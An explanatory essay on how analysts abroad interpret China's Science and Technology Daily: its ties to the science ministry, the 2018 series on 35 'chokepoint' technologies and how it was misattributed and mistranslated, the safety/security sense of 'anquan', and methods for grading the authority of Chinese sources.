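# How DigiChina, Concordia AI and other analysts read Science and Technology Daily

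## What Science and Technology Daily is and who reads it abroad

Science and Technology Daily (科技日报, *Keji Ribao*) is a Beijing newspaper published under China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). It covers science, technology and related government policy. Analysts abroad, and some in Beijing who write in English, translate articles from it and similar official media because these sometimes contain details that laws and plans leave out. The newspaper runs many kinds of article, and only some carry the view of a government body.

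### The newspaper and its ministry

The paper first appeared on 1 January 1986 as *China Science and Technology News* (中国科技报) and took its present name a year later. Its president at its thirtieth anniversary gave this history in Science and Technology Daily's *寄语* (2016), a page of messages to readers, and added that Deng Xiaoping had twice written out the paper's name by hand. The idea for the paper came from Tong Dalin, a deputy head of the State Science and Technology Commission, which became MOST in 1998. Lin Zixin, the first president and editor-in-chief, recalled in Science and Technology Daily's *科技日报出版10000期纪念特辑* (2014), a supplement for the ten-thousandth issue, that Tong was an old newspaperman who saw that the economy, culture and education each had a paper but science did not. The State Council, China's cabinet, then founded the paper and gave it the rank of a vice-ministry.

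The paper had published ten thousand issues by July 2014, or about 350 a year, so for most of its life it came out nearly every day. In 2024 a copy cost 2 yuan and a month's subscription 33 yuan, according to the imprint of a Science and Technology Daily (2024) page. The paper also has a journal, a website and a mobile app. Its English weekly edition began on 1 July 2021, the centenary of the Chinese Communist Party. Science and Technology Daily's *Editors' Preface to the First Issue* (2021) says the edition grew out of an information service for foreign professionals in China and would explain the country's science to a wider audience. The English edition has therefore been written for foreigners from the start, so anyone who wants to know what Chinese officials and scientists were reading needs the Chinese edition.

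The Ministry of Science and Technology manages the paper under an arrangement called 代管 (*daiguan*), from 代, to act for someone else, and 管, to manage. Duty 15 in the ministry's 2023 budget, *科学技术部2023年度部门预算* (2023), consists only of 代管 and the newspaper's name. Duty 14, which concerns the National Natural Science Foundation, a large funder of basic research, uses the fuller 负责管理, "responsible for managing", followed by several lines on how the two bodies divide the work. The newspaper is not among the 24 subordinate units in that budget or on the ministry's *Affiliated Agencies* page. The duty list does not say for whom the ministry acts. Lin's account suggests it is the State Council, which founded the paper and could have placed it under the ministry's management, but that is a guess.

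The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translates 代管 as "under the auspices of" in the source note to *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2021). The translation also calls the paper a weekday newspaper. "Under the auspices of" is a fair translation of the word, but rather mild as a description of the paper's relationship with the Ministry of Science and Technology. The paper's president, Wu Jing, belongs to the ministry's party leading group, the small committee through which the party runs the ministry, and is listed with the minister and vice ministers on the ministry's *Leadership* page. The president in 2016 was also a member of the group. The paper's president is therefore in a position to know what the ministry's leaders want, but this does not show that those leaders saw or approved a particular article.

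CSET's *What China Needs*, an excerpt from the magazine The Wire China, describes the newspaper more loosely as "the official outlet" of MOST. That is accurate enough as a description of ownership, but misleading if a reader takes each article for a ministry statement.

### One newspaper with several jobs

Xi Jinping sent the staff of Science and Technology Daily a letter on the paper's fortieth anniversary, 1 January 2026, and the science minister, Yin Hejun, read it out at a meeting in Beijing. *Xi congratulates Science and Technology Daily on its 40th anniversary* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi credited the paper with promoting the party's theories, interpreting science policy, reporting achievements and popularising scientific knowledge. He asked it to tell China's innovation stories well and to reflect the voices of science and technology workers, to support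 technological self-reliance.

What an article shows depends on which of these jobs it does. A piece that interprets a policy normally explains one that an office has already adopted, so the analyst should find the policy itself. A report of a laboratory's success shows what the laboratory, or the ministry behind it, was happy to see in print. An explainer on how language models work may show nothing about policy, even if it appears in the same week as a new AI regulation.

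The request about scientists' voices makes the paper harder to interpret. Yin explained in Science and Technology Daily's *Celebration Held to Mark S&T Daily Milestone* (2026) that the paper should reflect those voices so that people rally more closely around the cause of science and technology. So when a researcher complains in its pages about, say, a shortage of computing power, the same words could serve at least two purposes. The editors may be passing a grievance up to officials who had not planned to act on it, or they may be preparing readers for a decision that officials have already made.

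Some of the complaints in the paper are surely just the writers' own and don't reflect the intentions of the State Science and Technology Commission. In the supplement for the ten-thousandth issue, the historian of science Jiang Xiaoyuan recalled writing pieces full of sighs and grumbling for the paper in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when research money was short. Two of them, from 1993 and 1994, were funeral orations for scholarly series on the history of science and of Chinese astronomy.

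A single article often mixes these jobs. The 2024 page with the price on it carries a long feature on an industrial research institute in Jiangsu province. The reporter interviews the institute's president, calls the institute a testing ground for reform of the science system, and explains an ownership model in which research teams hold the controlling share. Long Guoqiang, a deputy head of the State Council's Development Research Center, calls the institute a national leader among research organisations of its type. The article therefore reports an achievement, explains policy, and carries an endorsement from an official who works outside MOST. An analyst could fairly conclude that Long likes the model, but would need other evidence to conclude that MOST means to spread it across China.

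The paper is also under pressure to publish good news. At the anniversary meeting Yin asked it to raise society's confidence in innovation. In its 2023 budget, the ministry set its General Office targets of at least 950,000 science and technology news reports that year and at least 85 percent favourable comments from the public online. No single newspaper could produce 950,000 reports, so the first target must cover the media at large. Still, a ministry with such a target will generate many articles that serve mainly to add to the count. That is one reason foreign analysts took such interest in the paper's 2018 series on technologies that China could not make for itself.

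In the 2016 messages, the editors called the paper the party and state's main front for science publicity, and promised to rely on and serve the departments in charge of science. They also looked forward to a media business group that would balance the paper's public and commercial functions. Revenue is therefore a third motive, alongside publicity and policy, although an outsider can rarely tell from reading the articles which ones it shaped.

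### Where MOST stands in AI policy

Even if an article does carry the ministry's view, MOST is only one of several bodies that make Chinese policy on AI, and since 2023 it has not been the senior one even in science.

In March 2023 China's leaders created the Central Science and Technology Commission, a party body, and placed it above the ministry. The Diplomat's *The Party Rules* (2023) describes this as part of a wider trend under Xi of party organs gaining power at the expense of government ministries. By 2025 Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, headed the commission, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

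MOST lost responsibilities in the same reform. It now supervises research programmes but no longer helps evaluate or manage individual projects, and several of its functions went to other ministries. Its March 2023 budget, which still followed the old duties, lists centres for rural technology, biotechnology and the sustainable-development programme Agenda 21 among the ministry's units, but the later page of affiliated agencies includes none of them. The Hoover Institution (2025) uses the neutral word "rescoped" to describe the change to the ministry.

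It is not clear that MOST came out weaker, despite the duties it lost. MacroPolo, formerly the China think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, compared the new ministry to a more powerful version of the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, with specialists who carry out the top leadership's decisions. The reform plan also made the ministry responsible for the commission's office work, so it may have less to run but better access to that senior body. An article in the ministry's newspaper on research priorities could now indirectly reflect the commission's thinking, while an article on farming technology concerns work that has largely moved out of the ministry.

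On AI itself, MOST has mostly promoted research and worked on ethics. CSET has translated the ministry's August 2019 guidelines on how cities could apply to become AI pilot zones, as well as its announcement of an expert group on AI innovation. The ministry has tended to share the drafting of ethics rules with other bodies. It released draft guidelines on the governance of science ethics in July 2021, but the general offices of the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the final text in March 2022, according to the translator's note to CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). The ministry wrote the review procedures that followed in 2023 jointly with bodies including the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a committee of the Central Military Commission, according to CSET's translation (2025).

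The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issues most of the binding rules for companies that offer AI services to the public. It issued the interim measures on generative AI in July 2023 with six other bodies, including the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles the industrial side. Concordia AI reports that MIIT set up a technical committee on AI standards in December 2024, and that by March 2025 the committee had a draft plan for standards, with most of the work due in two to three years. A separate cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a framework for governing AI safety in September 2024. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planner, has also begun to mention AI safety in its reports.

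When Science and Technology Daily states what AI companies must do, it appears to be describing rules that other agencies are responsible for. The statement may be accurate, and readers can check it against Cyberspace Administration or MIIT sources.

### Who reads it abroad

The newspaper had American readers long before anyone looked to it for AI policy. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a US government translation service, translated foreign press and technical writing into English for officials and researchers. The 10 March 1992 issue of JPRS's *Science & Technology China* contains 43 items, nine of them from *Keji Ribao*. The nine are a fair sample of the paper's range: provisional measures from the State Science and Technology Commission on choosing basic research projects, the commission's statistics on high-tech zones, short news reports on a new science park in Gansu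 and a liquid-crystal research centre, and an essay urging technologies with both military and civilian uses. The longest front-page article translated in the issue was a signed review of Chinese science by Song Jian, who headed the commission.

JPRS printed the newspaper's date with each item and usually the author, so a reader in Washington could tell a reporter's story from a text by the official in charge. But the issue appeared eight months after the liquid-crystal report and nearly three months after the most recent of the nine items.

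CSET is the closest present-day counterpart. Based in Washington, it studies the security implications of new technologies and publishes translations of Chinese documents alongside its own analysis. It opened in 2019 with a $55 million grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy. CSET also published the fullest English-language study of Science and Technology Daily, which examines the newspaper's 2018 series about imported technologies.

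DigiChina, at Stanford University, has published translations and analysis of Chinese technology policy since 2017. Its main funder is the Ford Foundation, and earlier money came from an AI ethics initiative at Harvard and MIT. The project began informally among people at different think tanks, consultancies and universities. It was then hosted by the think tank New America, with the Leiden Asia Centre in the Netherlands as a partner. Its editor, Graham Webster, said in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance* that the project was a response to people in Washington who kept insisting that China's technology policy was secret, when much of it was public for anyone who read Chinese. DigiChina mainly translates laws, regulations, policy documents and political speeches, so its experience is a guide to reading official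 texts in general, and only indirectly to reading this newspaper.

The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin studies China's politics, economy and technology, largely for European policymakers. The Mercator Foundation, a private German foundation, set it up in 2013 and remains its main funder.

Concordia AI, based in Beijing, covers AI safety in China in an English-language newsletter and in longer *State of AI Safety in China* reports. For most developments, the newsletter separates the facts, under "Background", from its interpretation, under "Implications". The issue for early 2025 draws on speeches, an emergency plan, draft standards and an essay from a think tank close to the security authorities. Its source most like Science and Technology Daily is *China Information Security*, a journal overseen by a government cybersecurity body, in which researchers from several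 institutions had published commentaries on TC260's safety framework.

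## Choosing and translating an article

Science and Technology Daily prints far more than anyone translates, so readers of English see only a selection. Interpret: China, a translation project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, publishes its selection criteria. Its staff and outside experts consider the affiliations and reputation of the publisher and author, and how widely others cite the document. They also consider whether it shows the range of opinion in a debate, whether it gives the official line or a new argument that might influence policy, and whether it is meant to "signal" a position to readers in China or abroad.

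A translator who applies these criteria has to interpret a text before translating it. Calling an article a signal requires some idea of who wanted it printed, and English readers receive that idea along with the text. Choosing by citation also favours articles that have already attracted attention. The Center for Strategic Translation, which adds introductions and glossaries to its translations, looks for documents "of historic or strategic value", a standard that a report on a new laboratory in Gansu will rarely meet.

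Someone who knows the newspaper only from recent translations could therefore think it is full of frank admissions of weakness. The US government's JPRS translations of 1992, which included zone statistics and science parks, gave a duller and probably more accurate picture. Selected translations also can't show how often the paper writes about a subject such as AI risk. An analyst has to search the Chinese edition to find that out.

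Foreign analysts can also choose only from sources they can access. In April 2023 CNKI, China's main database of academic papers, cut off many foreign subscribers from parts of its collection, including dissertations and conference proceedings. Some Chinese government websites block visitors from abroad. Newspapers have mostly stayed easier to reach, so foreign analysts may come to rely on them regardless of how informative they are.

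### The 35 articles of 2018

The best-known translation from Science and Technology Daily concerns a series on technologies that China had to import. On 16 April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had sold products to Iran and North Korea despite US sanctions. ZTE depended on American chips, and the ban nearly put it out of business. Three days later the newspaper began its series, according to The China Project's *China should stop exaggerating its technological advancements, says state-owned newspaper editor* (2018). By 3 July it had published 35 articles, each about a single technology, and most started on the front page.

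Liu Yadong, then the editor-in-chief, gave a reason for the series in a speech in Beijing on 21 June. Cinemas had recently been showing *Amazing China*, a propaganda documentary about the country's achievements under Xi Jinping. The South China Morning Post's *China must stop fooling itself it is a world leader in science* quotes Liu as wanting the public to know where China "is not amazing, and is enslaved to others". Liu complained that people who hyped Chinese science had fooled the country's leaders as well as the public. The China Project adds the diplomatic worry that boasting gave foreigners grounds to call China a threat.

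According to this account, the series was an editor's response to boastful coverage, and several details fit. Three days is a short time for a ministry to act. The articles have reporters' bylines, and one reporter, Gao Bo, wrote at least five of them. Interns wrote the articles on lidar (a laser sensor used in self-driving cars) and scanning electron microscopes.

But the series also suited a campaign by China's leaders. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Puts 'Indigenous Innovation' and 'Core Technologies' at the Center* records that on 20 April, the day after the first article, Xi told a conference on cybersecurity that "core technologies" were important instruments of the state. He returned to the subject on 28 May in a speech to the country's leading scientists. DigiChina's translation, *Xi Jinping*, places the speech among statements and media events that showed the government's resolve to develop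 such technologies at home. Liu may have had both a personal motive and encouragement from officials. No public evidence shows that MOST ordered the series or chose the technologies it covered.

Chemistry World's *Policy change looks to move away from scientific hype* took Liu's speech as a sign that China was giving up extravagant promotion of its science. This reading had some support in 2018, when the government reportedly told media to play down its industrial plan Made in China 2025, and the nationalist Global Times praised Liu. If this was a change of policy, it didn't last. By Science and Technology Daily's fortieth anniversary, the science minister was asking the paper for news that would raise confidence.

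Official bodies do issue lists of this kind, but theirs look different. The China Association for Science and Technology, an official federation of scientific societies, has named the country's most pressing scientific and engineering problems every year since 2018. Xinhua's *China releases list of key science, engineering challenges amid tech push* (2025) reports that the association announced 30 items at its annual meeting that year, after a selection process. The state also studied chokepoints separately. According to the Jamestown Foundation, China's natural science foundation began funding a team of experts on the problem in April 2019, nine months after the newspaper had finished.

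### How 35 articles became Beijing's list

On 24 September 2020 the web portal of the China Education and Research Network, an academic computer network that Tsinghua and other universities run under the Ministry of Education, posted short excerpts from all 35 articles. The page credits the newspaper in its first sentence and describes the rest as excerpts. CSET translated the page in May 2021 and called it a "PRC Ministry of Education summary" from the ministry's website, although the link in the translation leads to the portal. The English label made it look as if a second ministry had adopted the list, when an education portal had only reposted some popular journalism.

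The excerpts also left out much of what made the articles useful. According to the lidar excerpt, Chinese products have "almost no influence" and Velodyne, an American company, has over 80 percent of the market. *Key Details of the 35 "Chokepoint" Technologies*, an appendix that CSET later compiled from the full articles, gives a more hopeful picture. The head of the Chinese firm SureStar told the reporter that its 16-line lidar sold for $4,500, compared with about $4,000 for Velodyne's. A researcher on intelligent vehicles said that in solid-state lidar, a newer design without rotating parts, Chinese companies could start out as competitive as foreign ones.

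Something similar happened to an article on medical scanners. In the excerpt, China needs at least ten to twenty years to catch up. Wang Kun, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave that estimate for a case in which Chinese suppliers did all their own research from scratch. The full article then recommends a newer field, molecular imaging, where China was roughly level.

Readers of the excerpts could not know whose opinions these were. Neither could readers of Wenxuecity (2020), a Chinese-language site for readers overseas, which ran an article about America's "chokepoint" list on the same day. The article began with a remark by Bai Chunli, president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, about turning the US list of restricted technologies into a list of research tasks. It then said that, according to Science and Technology Daily, "this list" also included lithography machines,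 chips and so on, although Bai was talking about American restrictions and the newspaper was describing Chinese weaknesses. The article still credited the newspaper, but its chip entry put the best foreign mass production at 7 nanometres instead of the 10 in the excerpts on the education portal.

In May 2022 CSET published *Chokepoints*, a study by its translation manager, Ben Murphy, who repaired most of the damage by going back to the 35 original articles. The appendix gives each article's date, reporter and page, names the experts quoted, and separates their views from the reporter's. It has at least one error of its own. The cell on China's difficulties with lidar contains a robotics professor's remarks about force sensors, apparently pasted from another row.

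Murphy found that the worst dependencies were on products, especially high-end electronics and special steels, dominated by one or a few companies in the United States or allied democracies. One entry covers an example, the vacuum evaporators that deposit the light-emitting layer in high-end phone screens. Canon Tokki of Japan made between a handful and a dozen a year, at over $100 million each. The Chinese display maker BOE could start mass production of flexible screens early because it had managed to buy one.

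American readers would be more surprised that many Chinese companies depended on imports by choice. They preferred trusted foreign suppliers to domestic ones, despite industrial policy. Banks and telecoms companies would not consider a Chinese database system, because a failure would cost them too much. Makers of flat panels told the newspaper that importing a key material, indium tin oxide targets, "saves trouble", even though China mined the best indium and exported it to Japan. Murphy also found that breakthroughs in university laboratories often failed to reach the market, and that China was trying to replace imports by reverse engineering and buying foreign companies as well as doing its own research.

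These findings are plausible, and the detail is better than in any five-year plan. But many of the people quoted had something to gain from complaining. The lidar article relies on the heads of two Chinese lidar companies. In the chip article, an engineer asks why the state subsidises household appliances for villages but not computers with Chinese chips. The scanning electron microscope article has only one expert, who wants more investment in Chinese microscopes. These people know their industries well, but they are also likely to describe the gaps as large and fixable with public money. The series is good evidence that companies bought foreign parts, but weaker evidence of how dangerous that was for China.

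The series is even weaker evidence of what the leadership feared. Murphy's introduction opens with Xi's September 2020 warning about imported components and then turns to the newspaper, whose articles were by then two years old. Murphy correctly describes them as a newspaper series, but the study's subtitle calls the dependencies "China's Self-Identified" ones, and others soon left out the newspaper. The Register, a technology news site, wrote that CSET had translated documents naming the technologies "about which Beijing is most worried". The Wire China wrote of where "Beijing itself" saw the country trailing, though it did name the newspaper and call the series slightly dated. Even CSET's monthly roundup, CSET (2022), said that "a Chinese government agency" had published the articles.

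Murphy also wrote that the series had gone "largely unnoticed" outside the Chinese-speaking world, which is only partly right. The South China Morning Post and The China Project had covered it in June 2018, and China Policy, a Beijing consultancy, had summarised 30 of the technologies in English before the series ended. But English readers lacked the full set with names and figures.

Later writers describe the series differently. Chatham House, the London think tank, calls it "a series of newspaper articles". *Decoding China's Technology and Industrial Policy* (2024) describes the newspaper as MOST's official paper and calls the series the most complete and concrete list of bottleneck technologies, which may well be true of public lists. Neither source shows that any ministry used the 35 items to decide where to spend money.

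### What happened to lidar

The figures were already becoming outdated when CSET translated them, and those on lidar dated fastest. Velodyne, the company with the 80 percent share, merged with its American rival Ouster in February 2023, and the Chinese companies Hesai and RoboSense have since become leading suppliers of lidar for cars. In December 2023, five years after a newspaper intern described China's lidar industry as having almost no influence, the country's commerce ministry put lidar technology on its list of restricted exports (Sharwood, 2023, *China bans export of rare earth processing kit*).

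The list is still used, although its figures are out of date. The newsletter Baiguan used the 35 items to assess China's progress towards self-sufficiency in *China's self-sufficiency in 35 critical "stranglehold" technologies* (2025). In May 2026, the state broadcaster CGTN opened a success story with them. Its *The Art of Governance* (2026) recalls the 35 "bottleneck" technologies, including lidar, and then describes how China achieves breakthroughs from scratch. Liu had wanted the articles to deflate propaganda, but eight years later CGTN used them in propaganda to show how far China had come.

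An analyst who quotes the series today should present it as a record of 2018 and give that year in the same sentence as any figure. Otherwise, a reader who sees "over 80 percent" in a translation dated 2021 will naturally assume the number is recent.

### What the translator records

CSET puts a header on each translation with the title in both languages, the source and its date, a link to the Chinese, and the names of the translator and editor. The header of the 2021 translation had no author line, so it didn't credit the newspaper's reporters. CSET's *2025 Annual List of High Technology Achievement Industrialization Pilot Projects* (2026) names an office of the industry ministry as the author and links to an archived copy of the Chinese. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) also has archived copies, along with a translator's note on what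 had changed since the previous version. The link to the archived copy may be the most useful line in the header, because Chinese pages can disappear or become unreachable.

CSET's translators put their own words in square brackets to distinguish them from the newspaper's, and often print the Chinese after an important phrase, such as "controlled by others" (受制于人). The appendix also uses brackets for guesses. The article on rocket-engine steel is the only one of the 35 that names no foreign company or country, and a bracketed comment contains the reasonable guess that the newspaper may not have wanted to reveal whom China was copying.

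Ordinary translation mistakes can change which technologies appear on the list. China Policy's 2018 summary lists "synthetic aperture radar" for autonomous driving where the newspaper wrote about lidar. The Chinese term for lidar, 激光雷达, literally means "laser radar". Synthetic aperture radar is a different instrument, used mostly on aircraft and satellites to map the ground. CSET's 2021 translation lists "core algorithms", which someone looking for AI policy could easily misread, because the article is about controlling industrial robots. CSET's 2022 *Summary of Chokepoints* adds "for robotics".

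CSET also changed its word for the technologies the series covers. The Chinese term, 卡脖子, means to grip someone by the neck. CSET called them "stranglehold" technologies in 2021 and "chokepoint" technologies in 2022. The Global Times' *Ministry of Education draws talent cultivation plan to break foreign tech 'strangleholds'* also uses "stranglehold", which is closer to the Chinese because it implies both an attacker and a victim. A chokepoint is a narrow place that an opponent can close, so the word suits American readers wondering what the United States could cut off. CSET's roundup recommended the study as a guide to possible "leverage" over China.

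The China Project and CGTN use "bottleneck" for 卡脖子, which omits the idea of an opponent. Huo, Wu and Bao (2025), in *"Stranglehold" context*, distinguish 卡脖子 from an ordinary development bottleneck because it involves political intervention and economic coercion. Chinese scholars don't agree on the English either. Li and Fang (2024), in *Conceptual Discrimination of "Neck-jamming" Technology*, complain that the concept is ambiguous, and *Research Progress on Connotation Characteristics and Identification Methods of Strangle Technology* reviews methods for identifying such technologies. Anyone searching in English has to try all these translations or search for the Chinese term.

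The word *qiangguo* (强国) is hard to translate for a different reason. It combines "strong" and "country", and can mean either a strong country or making a country strong. DigiChina's lexicon translates *wangluo qiangguo* (网络强国) as "cyber superpower", and CSET's translators refer readers to that entry in their notes. "Superpower" conveys the slogan's ambition, but unlike "strong country", it may also suggest a wish to rival the United States. The state newspaper China Daily used a term between the two, "great power", in *科技强国 (kējì qiángguó): Great power in science and technology* (2018). But CSET also uses "great power" for 大国, literally "big country", in the series' headline about operating systems, so an English reader who saw both would think the Chinese used one term.

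The hardest word to translate in AI policy is *anquan* (安全), which can mean either "safety" or "security". The context usually shows which is meant. CSET's translation of the 2018 series renders *anquan* as "security" in "energy security" in the entry on gas turbines, and as "safety" in "food safety" in the one on microspheres. In writing about AI, either meaning often fits. The standards committee TC260 has *anquan* in its name, where the English is "cybersecurity", and in the title of its 2024 AI framework, where the official English is "safety".

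The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "security" or "safety". DigiChina mostly encountered it in laws on networks and data, and used "security" in its translations of the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, following their usual English names. Concordia AI, which writes for people concerned with the risks of advanced AI, uses "safety" in the titles of its reports and newsletter. Each choice suits its material, but a reader of both could mistake the difference in translation for a shift in Chinese policy from security to safety.

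The difference matters because Chinese rules use *anquan* for very different dangers. TC260's February 2024 requirements for generative AI services count text that violates "core socialist values" as an *anquan* risk, along with discrimination and infringements of people's rights. A foreign reader who sees "AI safety" may expect accidents or loss of control and miss that much of the document is about censorship. "AI security" suggests hackers and spies, and can hide a real concern with systems that fail. None of these AI examples comes from Science and Technology Daily, but its reporters write in the same language. When one of them mentions AI *anquan*, the translator can print 安全 in brackets after the English, and the analyst can check which harms the article describes.

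## Deciding whose view an article represents

An accurate translation can still mislead if the reader attributes the article's view to the wrong institution. Most English-language advice on this problem goes back to Alice Miller, a former China analyst at the CIA. In *Valedictory*, she traces the method of analysing state-controlled newspapers to American studies of Nazi propaganda during the Second World War. A government that uses the newspapers it controls as a tool of policy will print what suits that policy, so an analyst can infer the policy from what they print.

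Miller adds that competing views appear in restricted "internal" publications before China's leaders make a decision, and public media explain the decision afterward. This account fits an article that interprets a new regulation, but it fits Science and Technology Daily's 2018 series less well because the series seems to have begun with an editor's annoyance at boastful coverage.

### The three grades

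Michael Swaine of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, sorted Chinese sources into three grades with Miller's help. His 2012 paper, *Chinese Leadership and Elite Responses to the U.S. Pacific Pivot*, uses them to study China's reaction to the Obama administration's shift of attention to Asia. An authoritative text explicitly represents the regime's view, as a foreign ministry statement does. A quasi-authoritative text conveys the view of an important organisation indirectly, usually under a pen name in People's Daily, the party's main newspaper. Everything else, including scholars' signed articles, is non-authoritative.

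The grades follow a rule Miller gave Swaine, that authority is "determined by the place of the issuer in the institutional hierarchy", and newspapers rank by the standing of their sponsors. People's Daily belongs to the party's Central Committee, so its editorials outrank those of every other paper. The news agency Xinhua is the mouthpiece of the State Council, but Miller still rates its commentary as low-level because Xinhua doesn't endorse it as an institution.

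The grading made a large difference to Swaine's findings. Party, military and government media had published about a hundred non-authoritative pieces on the American shift, many of which accused Washington of trying to hold China down. Swaine found only a handful of authoritative or quasi-authoritative pieces, and the authoritative remarks were mostly mild answers to journalists at press conferences. Someone who counted articles without grading them would have described a much angrier government. Yet Swaine thought China's leaders probably shared many of the harsher suspicions, since authoritative texts show what a government will commit itself to in public, not necessarily what its leaders think.

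Godwin and Miller (2013) rank the types of People's Daily article in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, their study of the warnings China gives before it uses military force.

| Type of article in People's Daily | Grade |
|---|---|
| Editorial department article (本报编辑部文章), extremely rare | Authoritative |
| Editorial (社论) | Authoritative |
| Commentator article (本报评论员文章) | Authoritative, lowest rung |
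| "Observer" (观察家) or "special commentator" (特约评论员) | Quasi-authoritative |
| Signed articles, news reports, minor commentary | Non-authoritative |

Before China attacked Vietnam on 17 February 1979, People's Daily commented on their border conflict in increasingly authoritative forms. It published its first authoritative comment on the border on 4 September 1978 and moved up to an editorial on 10 November. In another editorial on 25 December, the paper told Vietnam not to complain later that it had received no clear warning.

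Specialists disagree about how some bylines rank. Tsai and Kao (2013), in *Secret Codes of Political Propaganda*, place the "special commentator" above the ordinary commentator, because the office behind the article may outrank even the party's Central Propaganda Department. Godwin and Miller place it below, but they also warn that such bylines fall in and out of use, so an analyst has to know how the paper was using one at the time. In 2016 People's Daily ran a long piece on economic policy signed "An Authoritative Person". Miller recounts in *"Core" Leaders, "Authoritative Persons," and Reform Pushback* that even this byline provoked controversy among foreign observers.

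Tsai and Kao also identified the organisations behind more than 20 pen names. One of them, Ke Jiaoping (柯教平), sounds like an abbreviation of "science, technology and education commentary". It belongs to a writing team at People's Daily, so anyone who follows science policy has to read that paper as well as the science ministry's.

### Global Times and Zhong Sheng

The grades reached a wider audience in 2017 through The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?*, a visual guide to Chinese media. Graham Webster, later DigiChina's editor, probably wrote it with the Hong Kong designer Jason Li.

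The guide opens with headlines that gave too much weight to Global Times, a tabloid owned by People's Daily. After Donald Trump, then president-elect, spoke by phone with Taiwan's president, the Guardian reported in a headline that Chinese state media were urging China to plan to take Taiwan by force. CNN reported that state media had slammed Rex Tillerson, Trump's choice for secretary of state. Both stories relied on Global Times. The term "state media" was accurate because of the tabloid's ownership, but many readers would have taken it to mean the government. Miller thinks nothing in Global Times is authoritative in any meaningful sense, because it is a commercial paper and doesn't speak for its owner. According to the guide, official statements can take a couple of days to appear, so journalists on short deadlines use whatever is available.

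The other caution concerns Zhong Sheng (钟声), a People's Daily pen name that sounds like "voice of the centre". Swaine graded Zhong Sheng quasi-authoritative in 2012 and again a year later in *Chinese Views Regarding the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands Dispute*. An update to the guide reports that Swaine then changed the grade. In a later paper, Swaine called these articles "at best" a more prominent kind of non-authoritative source, though probably more important than ordinary academics' work.

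Not everyone has followed Swaine. A Lowy Institute article treats Zhong Sheng's 2025 commentaries on American tariffs as evidence of a party-state apparatus that is "confident, deliberate, and increasingly skilled at narrative shaping". The article also calls them "editorials", which would put them near the top of Godwin and Miller's hierarchy. Its account of China's position may well be right, but foreign ministry statements would be better evidence for it.

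### Applying the rule to Science and Technology Daily

Miller and Swaine built their scheme around People's Daily and foreign policy. Applying it to a ministry's newspaper and to science policy extends it beyond that use, and science has no series of crises comparable to those with Vietnam to check it against.

By Miller's rule, an unsigned editorial in Science and Technology Daily would speak for the paper and, at most, for MOST. Godwin and Miller put the editorials of national dailies other than People's Daily "a step or more removed" from its authority. The State Council's founding of Science and Technology Daily would not be enough to make its editorials speak for the whole government, since Miller doesn't accept even the commentary of Xinhua, which has a closer tie to the State Council, as authoritative. MOST answers to a party commission on science, and a minister is two levels below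 the premier in Godwin and Miller's ranking of leaders.

To tell whether an article is an editorial, the analyst should look in the Chinese edition for the label 社论 (editorial) or 本报评论员 (the paper's commentator). A missing byline is not enough evidence, because news briefs often have no byline and websites that repost articles may remove it.

A commentary signed by one of the paper's staff has less weight because it shows what one journalist wrote and an editor accepted. In *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, Lin (2025) explains the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework to the paper's English readers. The page also lists Lin as its editor. Lin says that "the Chinese government" drafted the framework with research organisations and companies, but doesn't name the agency in charge. The first version came from the standards committee TC260, so this wording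 may make the document sound more authoritative than it is. Lin also writes that the framework "signals China's commitment to multilateral cooperation". That line is a reporter's interpretation of the framework, which analysts looking for policy signals can read directly.

The safest assumption is that a scientist's signed article gives the scientist's own opinion. Miller asks whether specialists' articles in the Chinese press are like opinion pieces in the New York Times, which may have no political importance until a leader takes them up. That comparison seems a reasonable starting point for Science and Technology Daily, as long as the author holds no high office. Song Jian's signed review of Chinese science, which the paper published in the early 1990s, had authority because he ran the State Science and Technology Commission.

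An interview's authority also depends on who is speaking. Godwin and Miller count leaders' interviews as authoritative, and they have most confidence in the wording when Chinese media publish it, because officials have vetted it. An interview with the science minister might therefore be the most authoritative item in an issue, ahead of the paper's own editorial. An interview with the head of a lidar company shows only what that executive wants people to believe.

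A reprinted Xinhua report is not evidence of MOST's view. It counts as authoritative only when Xinhua marks it as an authorised release, and it then represents the view of whichever body authorised it. The choice to reprint can still be informative because, according to the 2017 guide, leaked censorship orders often require newspapers to use only Xinhua's text on a sensitive subject. One such order, reportedly from the week before Trump's first inauguration, covered all news of relations with the United States. These leaks are hard to authenticate. Still, if Science and Technology Daily usually sent its own reporters to cover a subject and suddenly printed only Xinhua copy, its editors would probably be following instructions.

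### The article on "multi-party co-governance"

Science and Technology Daily's *Establishing a Multi-Party Co-Governance Pattern to Promote the Safe and Orderly Development* (2025) appears in English translation on a Chinese government website, dated 9 September. The page lists the newspaper as its source but names no author. The original may have had a byline, as the 2018 series did before an education portal excerpted it and dropped the reporters' names. Unless the Chinese edition labels the article as an editorial or commentator piece, it belongs in the non-authoritative grade.

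The contents suggest an author from outside MOST. The article praises "smart policing", calls for a trustworthy workforce in "intelligent security services" and proposes an "AI Security Week" to educate the public. These sound more like the interests of a policing or public security specialist than of a science ministry, though that is a guess.

The article explains the State Council's August 2025 *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "AI Plus" Initiative*, a plan to spread AI through research, industry and public services. It attributes several points directly to the *Opinions*, including six key actions, a principle of "upholding security and controllability" and a requirement to establish "a new pattern of multi-party co-governance". If the *Opinions* contain these points, they are State Council policy, and an analyst should cite the *Opinions* for them. The State Council outranks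 MOST, so the newspaper adds nothing to their authority.

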